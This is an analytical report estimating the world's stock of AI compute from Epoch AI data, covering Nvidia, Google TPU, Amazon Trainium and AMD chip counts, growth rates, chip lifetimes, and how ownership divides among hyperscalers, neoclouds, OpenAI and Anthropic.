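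Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. That would also help explain why its estimates imply $126 billion of Hopper revenue when Huang gave a figure of $100 billion. But misallocated revenue can explain only part of the gap in Blackwell chips. The missing 460,000 chips would have cost about $18 billion, which is roughly all the Hopper revenue Epoch AI estimates for January to October 2025, and Nvidia was still selling Hoppers then. Hopper sales even rose in the quarter to July.

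Lower Blackwell prices seem a more likely explanation. Epoch AI's counts and prices imply about $100 billion of Blackwell revenue, and dividing that by 3 million chips gives an average price of $33,000. That is at the bottom of Epoch AI's price range for the B200 and below its range for the B300, but within the $30,000 to $40,000 that Huang mentioned in March 2024. Epoch AI uses the prices of chips sold in rack systems, and buyers of standalone chips paid somewhat less.

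Another Nvidia statement suggests an undercount. The company said that by April 2025 hyperscalers were installing almost 1,000 of the 72-chip racks a week. At that pace they would install about 936,000 chips in a quarter, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 651,000 Blackwell chips from April to June.

Component supplies put a rough upper limit on the number of chips. Epoch AI converts its chip counts into the silicon wafers, memory and packaging capacity needed to make them, allowing for manufacturing time and for chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. It then compares the result with estimates of total supply. If the chips needed more memory than the world produced, the count would be too high. A count that was 15% too low would be much harder to detect this way.

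### Later figures

The January 2026 run gives only about 720,000 H100e for Nvidia in the fourth quarter of 2025, because the revenue data ended on October 26. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) reports Epoch AI's later figure for the full quarter as 2,957,362. Epoch AI leaves its figures unrounded so that they add up more accurately, and warns against treating them as precise.

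Huang's more recent disclosures have been less useful for counting chips. Nvidia (2026) reports that he expects at least $1 trillion of revenue from 2025 through 2027, but that forecast is only in dollars. In October 2025, he forecast $500 billion of revenue from 20 million Blackwell and Rubin dies by the end of 2026. That is $50,000 per two-die chip, which is above Epoch AI's price range for any Blackwell chip. Either the $500 billion includes other equipment, such as networking, or Nvidia expected Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, to cost considerably more.

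In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-center revenue, almost as much as in all of fiscal 2025. If 80–85% of that was compute and every chip was a B300 at $43,000, Nvidia sold about 2 million chips in the quarter, or 5 million H100e. Nvidia had also started shipping Rubin systems, so a proper count would need an average price for those too.

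## The first world count and how fast the stock grows

On January 8, 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of more than 15 million H100e. Nvidia accounted for the largest share.

The count left out smaller designers, such as China's Cambricon, which Epoch AI has since added. It also left out older chips. Epoch AI's figures begin in early 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google and in 2024 for the other three.

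The table below adds up the quarterly estimates in a version from late January 2026. It stops at September 2025 because the next quarter's figures were still incomplete.

| Designer | H100e sold through September 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10.7 million | 64% |
| Google | 2.8 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 1.5 million | 9% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Total | 16.5 million | |

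The smaller shares are rough. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists two large corrections in the first three months. In late January, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPUs Google was buying, which raised its estimate of Google's compute by 36%, or about 800,000 H100e (the table includes this increase). In March, it began using sales volumes that Amazon had disclosed and cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from 2.5 million to 1.4 million. That removed about 740,000 H100e and lowered Amazon's share to around 6%. The two corrections nearly cancelled out in the world total.

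Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the power draw of all these chips at over 10 gigawatts, around twice the average consumption of New York City. That figure covers only the chips' rated power. Under the usual rule of thumb, which doubles chip power to estimate the power for a whole data center, the data centers would need more than 20 gigawatts.

### Bringing the total up to date

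The total through the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100e. The number of chips was also about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The two numbers match only because the many chips slower than an H100 happened to offset the newer, faster ones.

Epoch AI last revised the database on November 24, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and the stock has roughly doubled since the end of 2025. Two rough calculations give similar totals for September 2026:

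- Li found that 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times in a year. If that applies to the whole stock, the 16 million H100e of September 2025 became about 42 million.
- Designers sold about 4.5 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. If quarterly sales then grew at a rate of 2.5 times a year, the next three quarters added 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million. Added to 20 million, that also makes about 42 million.

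Both calculations rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The 9 million for the latest quarter may be a little high, because Google's TPUs contributed 2 million H100e and Nvidia's chips roughly 5 million, and the other designers together sold only about 0.6 million in the last quarter of 2025. A total of around 40 million seems reasonable.

### Why the growth rates differ

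| What grew | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's installed compute | 2019–2024 | 2.3× | 10 months |
| Compute sold per quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| Compute sold per quarter | 2023 | about 6× | under 5 months |
| Compute sold per quarter | since 2024 | about 2.5× | 9 months |
| World stock | 2025 | about 3× | 7–8 months |

Epoch AI fitted the 3.3 figure to the compute sold in each quarter, although it presents the figure as growth in total computing capacity. The figure therefore measures the same thing as the 2.5, over a different period. A trend that includes 2023 is steeper than one that starts in 2024, because companies rushed to buy the new H100 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In the January data, quarterly sales rose from 91,000 H100e at the end of 2022 to 534,000 a year later.

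The growth rate of 3.3 also depends a little on when each designer enters the data. AMD, Amazon and Huawei first appear in the first quarter of 2024, when they account for a quarter of the compute sold. Epoch AI expects this to have a minimal effect on the growth rate. Repeating the fit with only Nvidia and Google lowers the rate by about a tenth, which leaves it well within Epoch AI's 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

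The 2.3 figure comes from an older Epoch AI series that covers only Nvidia and measures the stock instead of sales. The series ends in 2024 and is probably a poor guide to the boom years. Its count of Hopper chips at the end of 2023 is less than half of what the newer database implies, and it shows Nvidia's stock growing by a factor of only 1.7 that year.

Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

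### How a stock can grow faster than its additions

In 2025 the world stock tripled, while the compute added during the year was only 2.7 times the amount added in 2024. This can happen when earlier additions grew even faster, because they leave only a small old stock for the new chips to join. Here is an example with round numbers, in millions of H100e, that starts from a stock of 2 million:

| Year | Added during the year | Stock at year end | Growth in additions | Growth in stock |
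|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | | |
| 2 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| 3 | 31.3 | 50.8 | 2.5× | 2.6× |
| 4 | 78.1 | 128.9 | 2.5× | 2.5× |

If additions keep growing 2.5 times a year, growth in the world stock will fall toward that rate from the tripling of 2025, even without any slowdown in sales.

Leaving out old chips has a similar effect. In the January data, the stock grew 5.6 times in 2023, from 0.28 million H100e to 1.57 million, but those totals exclude chips sold before 2022. In the older Nvidia series, the stock of the company's chips at the end of 2021 was about 3.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, or roughly 330,000 H100e if the rates are for 16-bit arithmetic. Adding these chips to both totals lowers the growth in 2023 to about 3.1 times. By the end of 2025 they would have made up less than 2% of the stock, so leaving them out now matters little.

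### More chips and better chips

The performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI. If total sales of compute grow 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips sold must also grow about 1.6-fold. Pilz and colleagues found the same even split between chip performance and chip count in the growth of the largest AI clusters.

A single year can look very different. The January data give these figures for two quarters a year apart:

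| | July–September 2024 | July–September 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold | 2.25 million | 2.70 million | 1.2× |
| H100e per chip | 0.60 | 1.44 | 2.4× |
| H100e sold | 1.36 million | 3.89 million | 2.9× |
| Rated power of the chips | 1.1 GW | 2.1 GW | 2.0× |

Most of this growth came from Nvidia's switch from Hopper to Blackwell. Nvidia sold about 3% fewer chips than a year earlier, but 2.9 times as much compute.

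The improvement per chip depends partly on what counts as a chip. A Blackwell chip contains two dies and an H100 contains one, and each Blackwell die is only about 26% faster than an H100 at 8-bit precision. Nvidia sold 1.8 times as many dies as a year earlier, and each had 1.6 times the compute on average. Some of the increase per die came from the decline of the slow H20, which fell from a quarter of Nvidia's chips to under 2% after the United States restricted its export to China.

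Rated power grew more slowly than compute because newer chips do more operations per watt. The table implies that operations per watt rose by a factor of about 1.4 in a year, in line with the 40% a year that Epoch AI finds for leading chips.

### When retired chips would matter

Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have worn out or been replaced from its count. It thinks a typical chip lasts three to six years, but notes that chip lifetimes are disputed.

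While sales grow quickly, the exact lifetime makes little difference. Suppose that yearly sales of compute have long grown by a factor *g*, and that every chip lasts *L* years. The retired share of all compute ever sold is then 1 ÷ *g*<sup>*L*</sup>:

| Growth in yearly sales | Retired share, 3-year life | Retired share, 6-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 6% | 0.4% |
| 1.5× | 30% | 9% |
| 1.2× | 58% | 33% |

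The actual error at the end of 2025 was probably smaller than the 6% in the first row, because sales in 2022 were low. If owners had scrapped every chip sold in 2022, the total would have fallen by only 1.4%. Scrapping every chip sold before 2024 would have lowered it by 8%.

If sales stopped growing, the real stock would level off at three to six years' worth of sales, but a running total of chips sold would keep rising, so the error would keep getting larger.

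Owners might also replace working chips early where electricity is scarce. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as many operations per watt as the A100 from 2020, so a company that cannot get more power could roughly triple a site's compute by replacing A100s with B200s. Few A100s are left in the total, but replacing H100s and H200s early would have a noticeable effect, because they made up about a fifth of the stock at the end of 2025 and probably around a tenth by September 2026.

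Chips usually stop being used for frontier training before they are retired. For Nvidia's leading chips from the V100 onward, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. After that, a chip can still run models for users or train smaller ones, so it belongs in the stock. However, an H100e of old chips may be worth less to a frontier developer than an H100e of new ones.

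### How many of the chips are running

Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), estimated that the industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 and was operating about 16 million. The 16 million figure is the amount sold by the end of September, which assumes that chips take one quarter to go into service. If they took two quarters, about 12 million would have been running.

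Short delays have a large effect because much of the stock is new. If sales grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, the latest quarter is about 20% of all compute ever sold, and the latest two quarters are 37%. If sales grew by a factor of 1.2 a year, a one-quarter delay would leave less than 5% of the stock idle.

The technology writer Ed Zitron argued in September 2026 that many of the chips sold are sitting in warehouses. This is partly compatible with You's estimate, which has 4 million H100e waiting at the end of 2025. The disagreement is over whether chips wait a few months or much longer.

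The best direct evidence on waiting times comes from CoreWeave. In May 2025 it said it took about three months after receiving hardware to install it and start earning money, and by late 2025 this had fallen to "within weeks". But CoreWeave's business depends on installing chips quickly, so other buyers may be slower. The wait may also start before the data center's owner receives anything, because Nvidia can record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker such as Dell.

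Nvidia's statement about its 72-chip racks also suggests that chips were not piling up in early 2025, because it implies that hyperscalers were installing Blackwell chips faster than Epoch AI estimates Nvidia was selling them. But that was before the largest Blackwell shipments, and Nvidia has an interest in showing that its customers use their chips.

You reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests strong demand. Owners are therefore unlikely to be storing chips because nobody wants them. But unused chips could still accumulate while rental prices rose if the chips were waiting for buildings or electricity.

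Electricity is therefore the more plausible reason for a long delay. The chips sold from July to September 2025 had a combined rating of about 2.1 gigawatts, so they needed over 4 gigawatts of facility power, or about four sites the size of New Carlisle. If that requirement doubled over the following year, as it had in the year before, the chips sold from July to September 2026 would have needed about eight such sites.

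The most direct test would be to add up the compute in data centers that are visibly running, but Epoch AI's database of sites covers too uncertain a share of operating compute to distinguish a one-quarter delay from a delay of two or three quarters.

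## Google's chips and what the largest cloud companies own

Google designs more AI compute than any company except Nvidia. Until 2026, it owned all its TPUs and rented them to customers rather than selling them, so there were no sales to count. Epoch AI instead estimates the number of TPUs from the published revenue of Broadcom, the chip company that supplies them. Google designs the overall architecture of each TPU, and Broadcom completes the design, orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and sells the chips to Google.

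### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Broadcom's AI revenue includes networking chips as well as custom AI chips for several customers. Its executives have said that custom chips bring in roughly 65–70% of it. For fiscal 2024, the calculation is:

- $12.2 billion of AI revenue × 65–70% = about $8.0–8.5 billion for custom chips
- minus about $1 billion from Meta, the other main customer = about $7.0–7.5 billion from Google

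In fiscal 2025, AI revenue was $20 billion, about $13 billion of it from custom chips. Epoch AI estimated Google's share of the custom-chip revenue in two ways. The first used analysts' estimates of around 90%, or $12 billion. The second assumed that Google's spending on TPUs grew as fast as its capital spending, which rose by about 75% that year, and gave $12–13 billion.

Epoch AI next estimates the price of a TPU, which Broadcom doesn't publish. It adds up the production costs: the processor, its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the packaging that joins the two, and smaller items such as the circuit board and testing. It then applies Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. The price is the cost ÷ (1 − margin), so at a margin of 60% a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

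| TPU version | Production cost | Price to Google | Central price |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

The margin is a large source of uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates it at 50–65%, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 to $14,300. The bank UBS estimated 55%, and Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, has rejected a suggestion of 45–50%. One semiconductor research firm's prices for the three older chips are close to Epoch AI's, but it put the TPUv7 at only $8,000. At that price, the same spending would buy 50% more TPUv7s than at Epoch AI's price. Two other reports, of $12,000 and $13,000, support Epoch AI's higher figure.

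The mix of versions matters even more, because a billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the v5e or 83,000 of the v7. Google has disclosed little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. They said that production switches quickly from one version to the next. This was the main reason Epoch AI revised its estimates in January 2026, raising Google's compute by 36% but the number of TPUs by only 5%.

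The method gives roughly 2 million TPUs a year in both 2024 and 2025. The average price therefore rose from about $3,600 to $6,000 as Google moved to larger chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the TPUs' total capacity at almost 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

Google gets far more rated compute for each dollar it spends on chips than a company that buys only from Nvidia. At $12,000, a TPUv7 works out at about $5,200 per H100e, compared with about $15,000 per H100e for Nvidia's B200. Part of the difference is that Google does its own architectural design and pays for that separately.

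### The third quarter of 2026

Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs from July to September 2026, around 65% more than in the previous quarter. The combined compute of these shipments rose faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips were more powerful. The chips averaged 2.5 H100e each, compared with 2.3 for a TPUv7, so the shipments probably included some next-generation chips.

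A rough calculation from Broadcom's accounts gives a similar figure. Broadcom had AI revenue of $16.7 billion in its third fiscal quarter and expected $21.7 billion in the next, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. July to September overlaps both quarters, so I estimate AI revenue for those months at about $20 billion. If 70% of that was for custom chips and Google's share of those was 78%, as the bank HSBC forecast for 2026, TPUs brought in $10.9 billion. At $12,000 each, that is about 910,000 chips. An average price of $13,600, which is plausible for a newer mix of chips, would give 800,000.

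Broadcom may no longer supply every TPU. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* reports that the Taiwanese company MediaTek designs the TPU 8i, a chip for inference. But Tan told investors that Broadcom had begun shipping the 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. If MediaTek sells any TPUs to Google directly, a count based on Broadcom's revenue will not include them.

The Next Web also gives a Google projection of 4.3 million TPUs for 2026. Somala and You's figures imply a total of about 1.3 million for the second and third quarters, which would leave 3 million for the first and fourth. That seems too many, so either the projection was too high or it includes chips that Broadcom doesn't ship.

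### Memory, packaging and wafers as a second check

The supply of components puts a rough upper limit on the number of TPUs, as it does for Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates how much Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used of three components:

- Advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC makes the processors
- HBM, from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron
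- CoWoS packaging, TSMC's method of joining processor and memory on a thin layer of silicon

This check works best when AI chips use nearly all of a component. The four designers took almost all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and almost all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025. The check is not very useful for logic wafers, because the four used only about 11% of the supply and phones, PCs and other products took the rest.

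The check is weaker for Google alone. Nvidia's chips used over 75% of the HBM by the end of 2025, so Google's used less than a quarter. A TPU count that was 20% too high would raise the total by less than 5%, probably too little to notice.

Both methods also depend on an assumed price for memory. Memory grew from about half of the four designers' component costs in early 2024 to two-thirds by the end of 2025. At that share, a memory price 15% above Epoch AI's assumption would raise the estimated price of a TPU by 10% and lower the estimated number of TPUs by 9%. Epoch AI expects the current HBM shortage to last through 2027, so the memory price may be hard to estimate.

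### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon designs its Trainium chips largely in-house, through its subsidiary Annapurna Labs, and pays about $4,000 for a Trainium2, according to SemiAnalysis. Its outside design partners earn much less from the work than Broadcom does from TPUs, so their revenue is a poor basis for counting Trainium chips.

Epoch AI first estimated the number of Trainium2 chips from data centers. It estimated that two sites Amazon runs for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about a million of them at the end of 2025. It then guessed how many were elsewhere and arrived at a total of 2.5 million, which it later cut to Amazon's own figure of 1.4 million. The two sites therefore held about 70% of all Trainium2s, rather than the roughly 40% that the first estimate implied.

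Packaging data would have given a better estimate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used allocations of TSMC's CoWoS packaging to forecast that 1.1 million Trainium2s would be produced that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI attributes to 2024 brings the two-year total to about 1.4 million.

A Trainium2 has about two-thirds of an H100's rated speed, so 1.4 million of them equal about 0.9 million H100e. Amazon also has between 200,000 and a million older chips, but they are so slow that even a million would make up only about a fifth of the compute in Amazon-designed chips. Epoch AI's total leaves out the newer Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025.

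### Dividing Nvidia's chips among their owners

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are easy to assign to owners because, until the end of 2025, they belonged to the companies that designed them. Nvidia's chips go to many buyers, so Epoch AI starts with what Nvidia tells investors about its largest customers.

The categories in those statements change. "Large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, accounted for about 50% of data-center revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Two quarters later, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta, accounted for "slightly over 50%". The percentage barely changed even though Meta buys more than a tenth of Nvidia's output, so the share bought by the other four had fallen. Hyperscalers accounted for 56% in the quarter to October 2026, according to Nvidia's results.

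To divide this revenue among companies, Epoch AI used estimates from Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia:

| Company | Share of Nvidia's total revenue (Bloomberg, January 2025) | Nvidia AI chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Share of data-center revenue, 2024 (Epoch AI) | Same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19% | 485,000 | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 9.3% | 224,000 | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 7.5% | 196,000 | 8% | 9% |
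| Google | 5.6% | 169,000 | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | – | 125,000 | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI's percentages are higher than Bloomberg's partly because only about 88% of Nvidia's revenue comes from data centers, and the rest includes gaming chips, which hyperscalers have little use for.

Capital spending (capex) provides a check on these shares, especially for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. According to the analysts' figures, each company spent about 30% of its 2024 capex on Nvidia equipment. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, the portion of its capex spent on Nvidia equipment would have fallen while it was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the estimate to 13% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, or about $26 billion of Meta's $72 billion capex.

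Oracle spent about half as much as Meta. But Oracle leases its buildings, so nearly all its capex goes on equipment, and Epoch AI gives it more than half of Meta's share. The Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle equips for OpenAI, gives some support for this. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene had about 250,000 H100e by September. About half of those purchases is a lot for one site, but Abilene was Oracle's biggest project.

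Capex is much less informative for Google and Amazon. Google spent around $90 billion in 2025, more than Meta, but an unknown part went on buildings and equipment for TPUs. Amazon spent the most of any hyperscaler, but a large minority went on warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Peddie's *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, now expects to spend $195–205 billion in 2026, roughly double its 2025 capex. That total does not show how many Nvidia chips Google is buying.

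The last adjustment is for discounts. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less than neoclouds for the same servers. If hyperscalers account for half of Nvidia's revenue, a 10% discount gives them about 6% more chips than they would get at the average price. Epoch AI therefore raises its estimates of their chip counts by 3–6%.

### Who owned the stock at the end of 2025

After these adjustments, Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers hold around 60% of all Nvidia compute. Nvidia had sold about 13.7 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the five held about 8.2 million. The Nvidia column below divides this among them in the ratio 21:12:9:9:7, roughly the average of their 2024 and 2025 shares. Omdia estimated that Meta bought half of AMD's MI300X chips in 2024, Microsoft 30% and Oracle just over 10%, and we assume similar shares for the AMD column.

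| Owner | Nvidia | Own design | AMD | Total (million H100e) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.3 | almost 4 | – | about 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.0 | – | 0.3 | 3.3 | 17% |
| Amazon | 1.3 | 0.9 | – | 2.2 | 11% |
| Meta | 1.7 | – | 0.5 | 2.2 | 11% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | – | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6% |
| Chinese companies | | | | just over 1 | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | – | – | 0.85 | 4% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | – | – | 0.55 | 3% |
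| Everyone else | | | | about 3.5 | 18% |

The totals for Google, xAI, CoreWeave and China follow Epoch AI's published estimates. The totals for the other four hyperscalers are rougher, and the order of Amazon and Meta could easily be reversed. Epoch AI leaves out the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and deployed, as well as those from Microsoft's smaller chip program.

Google uses its 5 million H100e for its cloud customers, Search and advertising, as well as for its AI lab, Google DeepMind. Microsoft and Meta rent extra capacity from other companies.

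### Why the hyperscalers' share varies

The five hyperscalers' 71% share at the end of 2025 was up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other statements of its research give "over 60%" or "two-thirds". Several choices can produce such figures:

- **Date.** The share passed two-thirds at some point between early 2024 and late 2025.
- **Companies.** Some definitions of hyperscaler leave out Oracle. The other four owned about 65%.
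- **Chips.** The share of Nvidia compute alone is around 60%. Adding TPUs and Trainium chips, which all belonged to hyperscalers, raises it.

A share of 71% is also "over 60%." Comparing two of these figures therefore shows little about whether ownership is becoming more concentrated, unless both cover the same companies and chips.

### Neoclouds and financing vehicles

CoreWeave is the largest neocloud, and its GPUs are the easiest to count because it reports its power capacity to investors. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU, including the rest of the server and other computing equipment. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which rose from 360 to 850 megawatts. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave bought Nvidia's chips in about the same mix as other customers outside China, and estimated from the increase in power that it added about 247,000 GPUs.

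CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025, or 852,000 including chips that did not yet have power. At typical rental prices, this fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion during the year, compared with actual revenue of $5.1 billion. The company expects to have about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026, twice as much as at the end of 2025.

There are at least dozens of other neoclouds, including Nebius, Nscale and Lambda, and Epoch AI thinks they may own most of the Nvidia compute it cannot assign to an owner. But CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, those 15 together hold less than 0.85 million H100e, and more than 2.5 million of the H100e in the table's last row belong to other owners.

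Some of this compute is in "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the United States promote in their national interest. Sales to these projects made up about 15% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that companies own most of the projects, so many of the chips also belong to neoclouds. The row includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e in September 2025, as well as national laboratories and businesses that run their own models. It also includes chips smuggled into China, because Nvidia recorded them as sold to other buyers.

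Ownership is also harder to assign when a company sets up a separate legal entity, often called a special purpose vehicle, that borrows money from investors, buys the chips and leases them back to the company. Epoch AI assigns these chips to the company that controls them. It counts all of Colossus 2 as xAI's, for example, although outside investors own part of it, and it expects a similar arrangement at Meta's planned Hyperion data center. A count based on legal ownership would therefore show less compute for xAI, and eventually for Meta, and more for investors.

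Broadcom has joined the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, CRN reports. The first $35 billion, for one gigawatt of Anthropic's computing, closed in June 2026. Who can train a model depends more on who controls the chips than on who legally owns them. Legal ownership matters if a borrower fails to pay, because the lenders may then be able to take the chips.

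### What outside TPU sales change

That gigawatt consists of TPUs that Google won't own. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI estimates that one gigawatt of computing equipment holds about 600,000 of them, or 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic would then own more compute than xAI or CoreWeave had at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis' *TPU InferenceX Full Steam* puts the direct purchases lower, at over 400,000 chips, with another 600,000 or more that Anthropic would rent from Google.

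Google has also begun selling TPU systems itself. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that deliveries to customers' data centers started in the second quarter of 2026 but that most of the revenue would come in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that by October Google was describing these sales as "a meaningful contributor" to its cloud growth. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, and Oracle will be the first large cloud company outside Google to offer them, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

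It is therefore no longer safe to assume that Google owns every TPU. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* estimates that more than 20% of TPU shipments from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 are direct sales to Anthropic. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, so 20% of that quarter's shipments would be 400,000 H100e.

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia sold roughly 5 million H100e, about 56% of it to hyperscalers. Chip designers other than Nvidia and Google sold perhaps 0.6 million. If half of that also went to hyperscalers and every TPU went to Google, hyperscalers bought about 67% of the quarter's compute. If 400,000 H100e of TPUs went to Anthropic instead, the figure falls to 62%. Both figures are below the 71% of the stock that hyperscalers owned at the end of 2025, so their share has probably stopped rising.

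Outside sales also make TPUs harder to count from revenue. If Anthropic's $21 billion of orders covers 600,000 chips, it is paying $35,000 for each, almost three times what Epoch AI estimates Google pays, probably because Anthropic is buying complete systems. Dividing the $21 billion by Google's estimated cost per chip would give 1.75 million chips instead.

Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue is also becoming harder to estimate. Tan told investors in June 2026 that Broadcom had a contract to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips in 2027 and expected to deploy 3 gigawatts of Meta's by the end of 2028, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. In 2024 Epoch AI could find Google's spending by subtracting the disclosed spending of one other customer, but from 2027 it will have to subtract the spending of several, and they may not all disclose it.

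## OpenAI and Anthropic: developers that rent their compute

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, yet OpenAI probably used more AI compute at the end of 2025 than any other frontier developer. OpenAI rents chips from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google until 2026, when it added CoreWeave and SpaceX. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. That company is very likely OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

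### What a contract gives and withholds

A long-term cloud contract reserves capacity for one customer, so the owner cannot use it for anything else until the contract ends. Google DeepMind, for example, has no access to the chips that Google rents to Anthropic. The customer decides what to run and can move chips between research and serving users. SemiAnalysis describes five years as a typical contract length.

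In return, the developer owes much of the money whether or not it has work for the chips. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's own customers, many of whom can cut their usage with little or no notice. (A company files an S-1 in the United States before selling shares to the public.) By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $121 billion of that is for Google's cloud. Anthropic also agreed to pay Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, according to *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (Axios, 2026).

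Some contracts are much easier to end. Anthropic began renting from SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, in May 2026. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms that the two companies filed:

| | Filed by SpaceX, June 2026 | Filed by Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total | about $44–46 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
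| Contract runs until | May 2029 | some time in 2029 |
| Either side can give 90 days' notice | after the first three months | from January and March 2027 |

The contracts run for about three years, but they guarantee Anthropic the chips for less than one year. SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily rent the capacity to others or use it for its own models, which compete with Anthropic's. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short guarantee.

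Developers have even less control when a cloud company sells access to their models and runs them on its own chips, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's. The developer may earn revenue from these chips but usually cannot move them to research. Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI's estimates probably leave this compute out for OpenAI, which does not pay for it, but include the equivalent for Anthropic, which does. In 2025, compute of this kind made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total.

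### From OpenAI's gigawatts to chips

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its power capacity over several years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the figures as follows (the last column is the power divided by the H100e):

| End of year | Power | H100e | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 1,940 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 1,550 |
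| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 1,090 |

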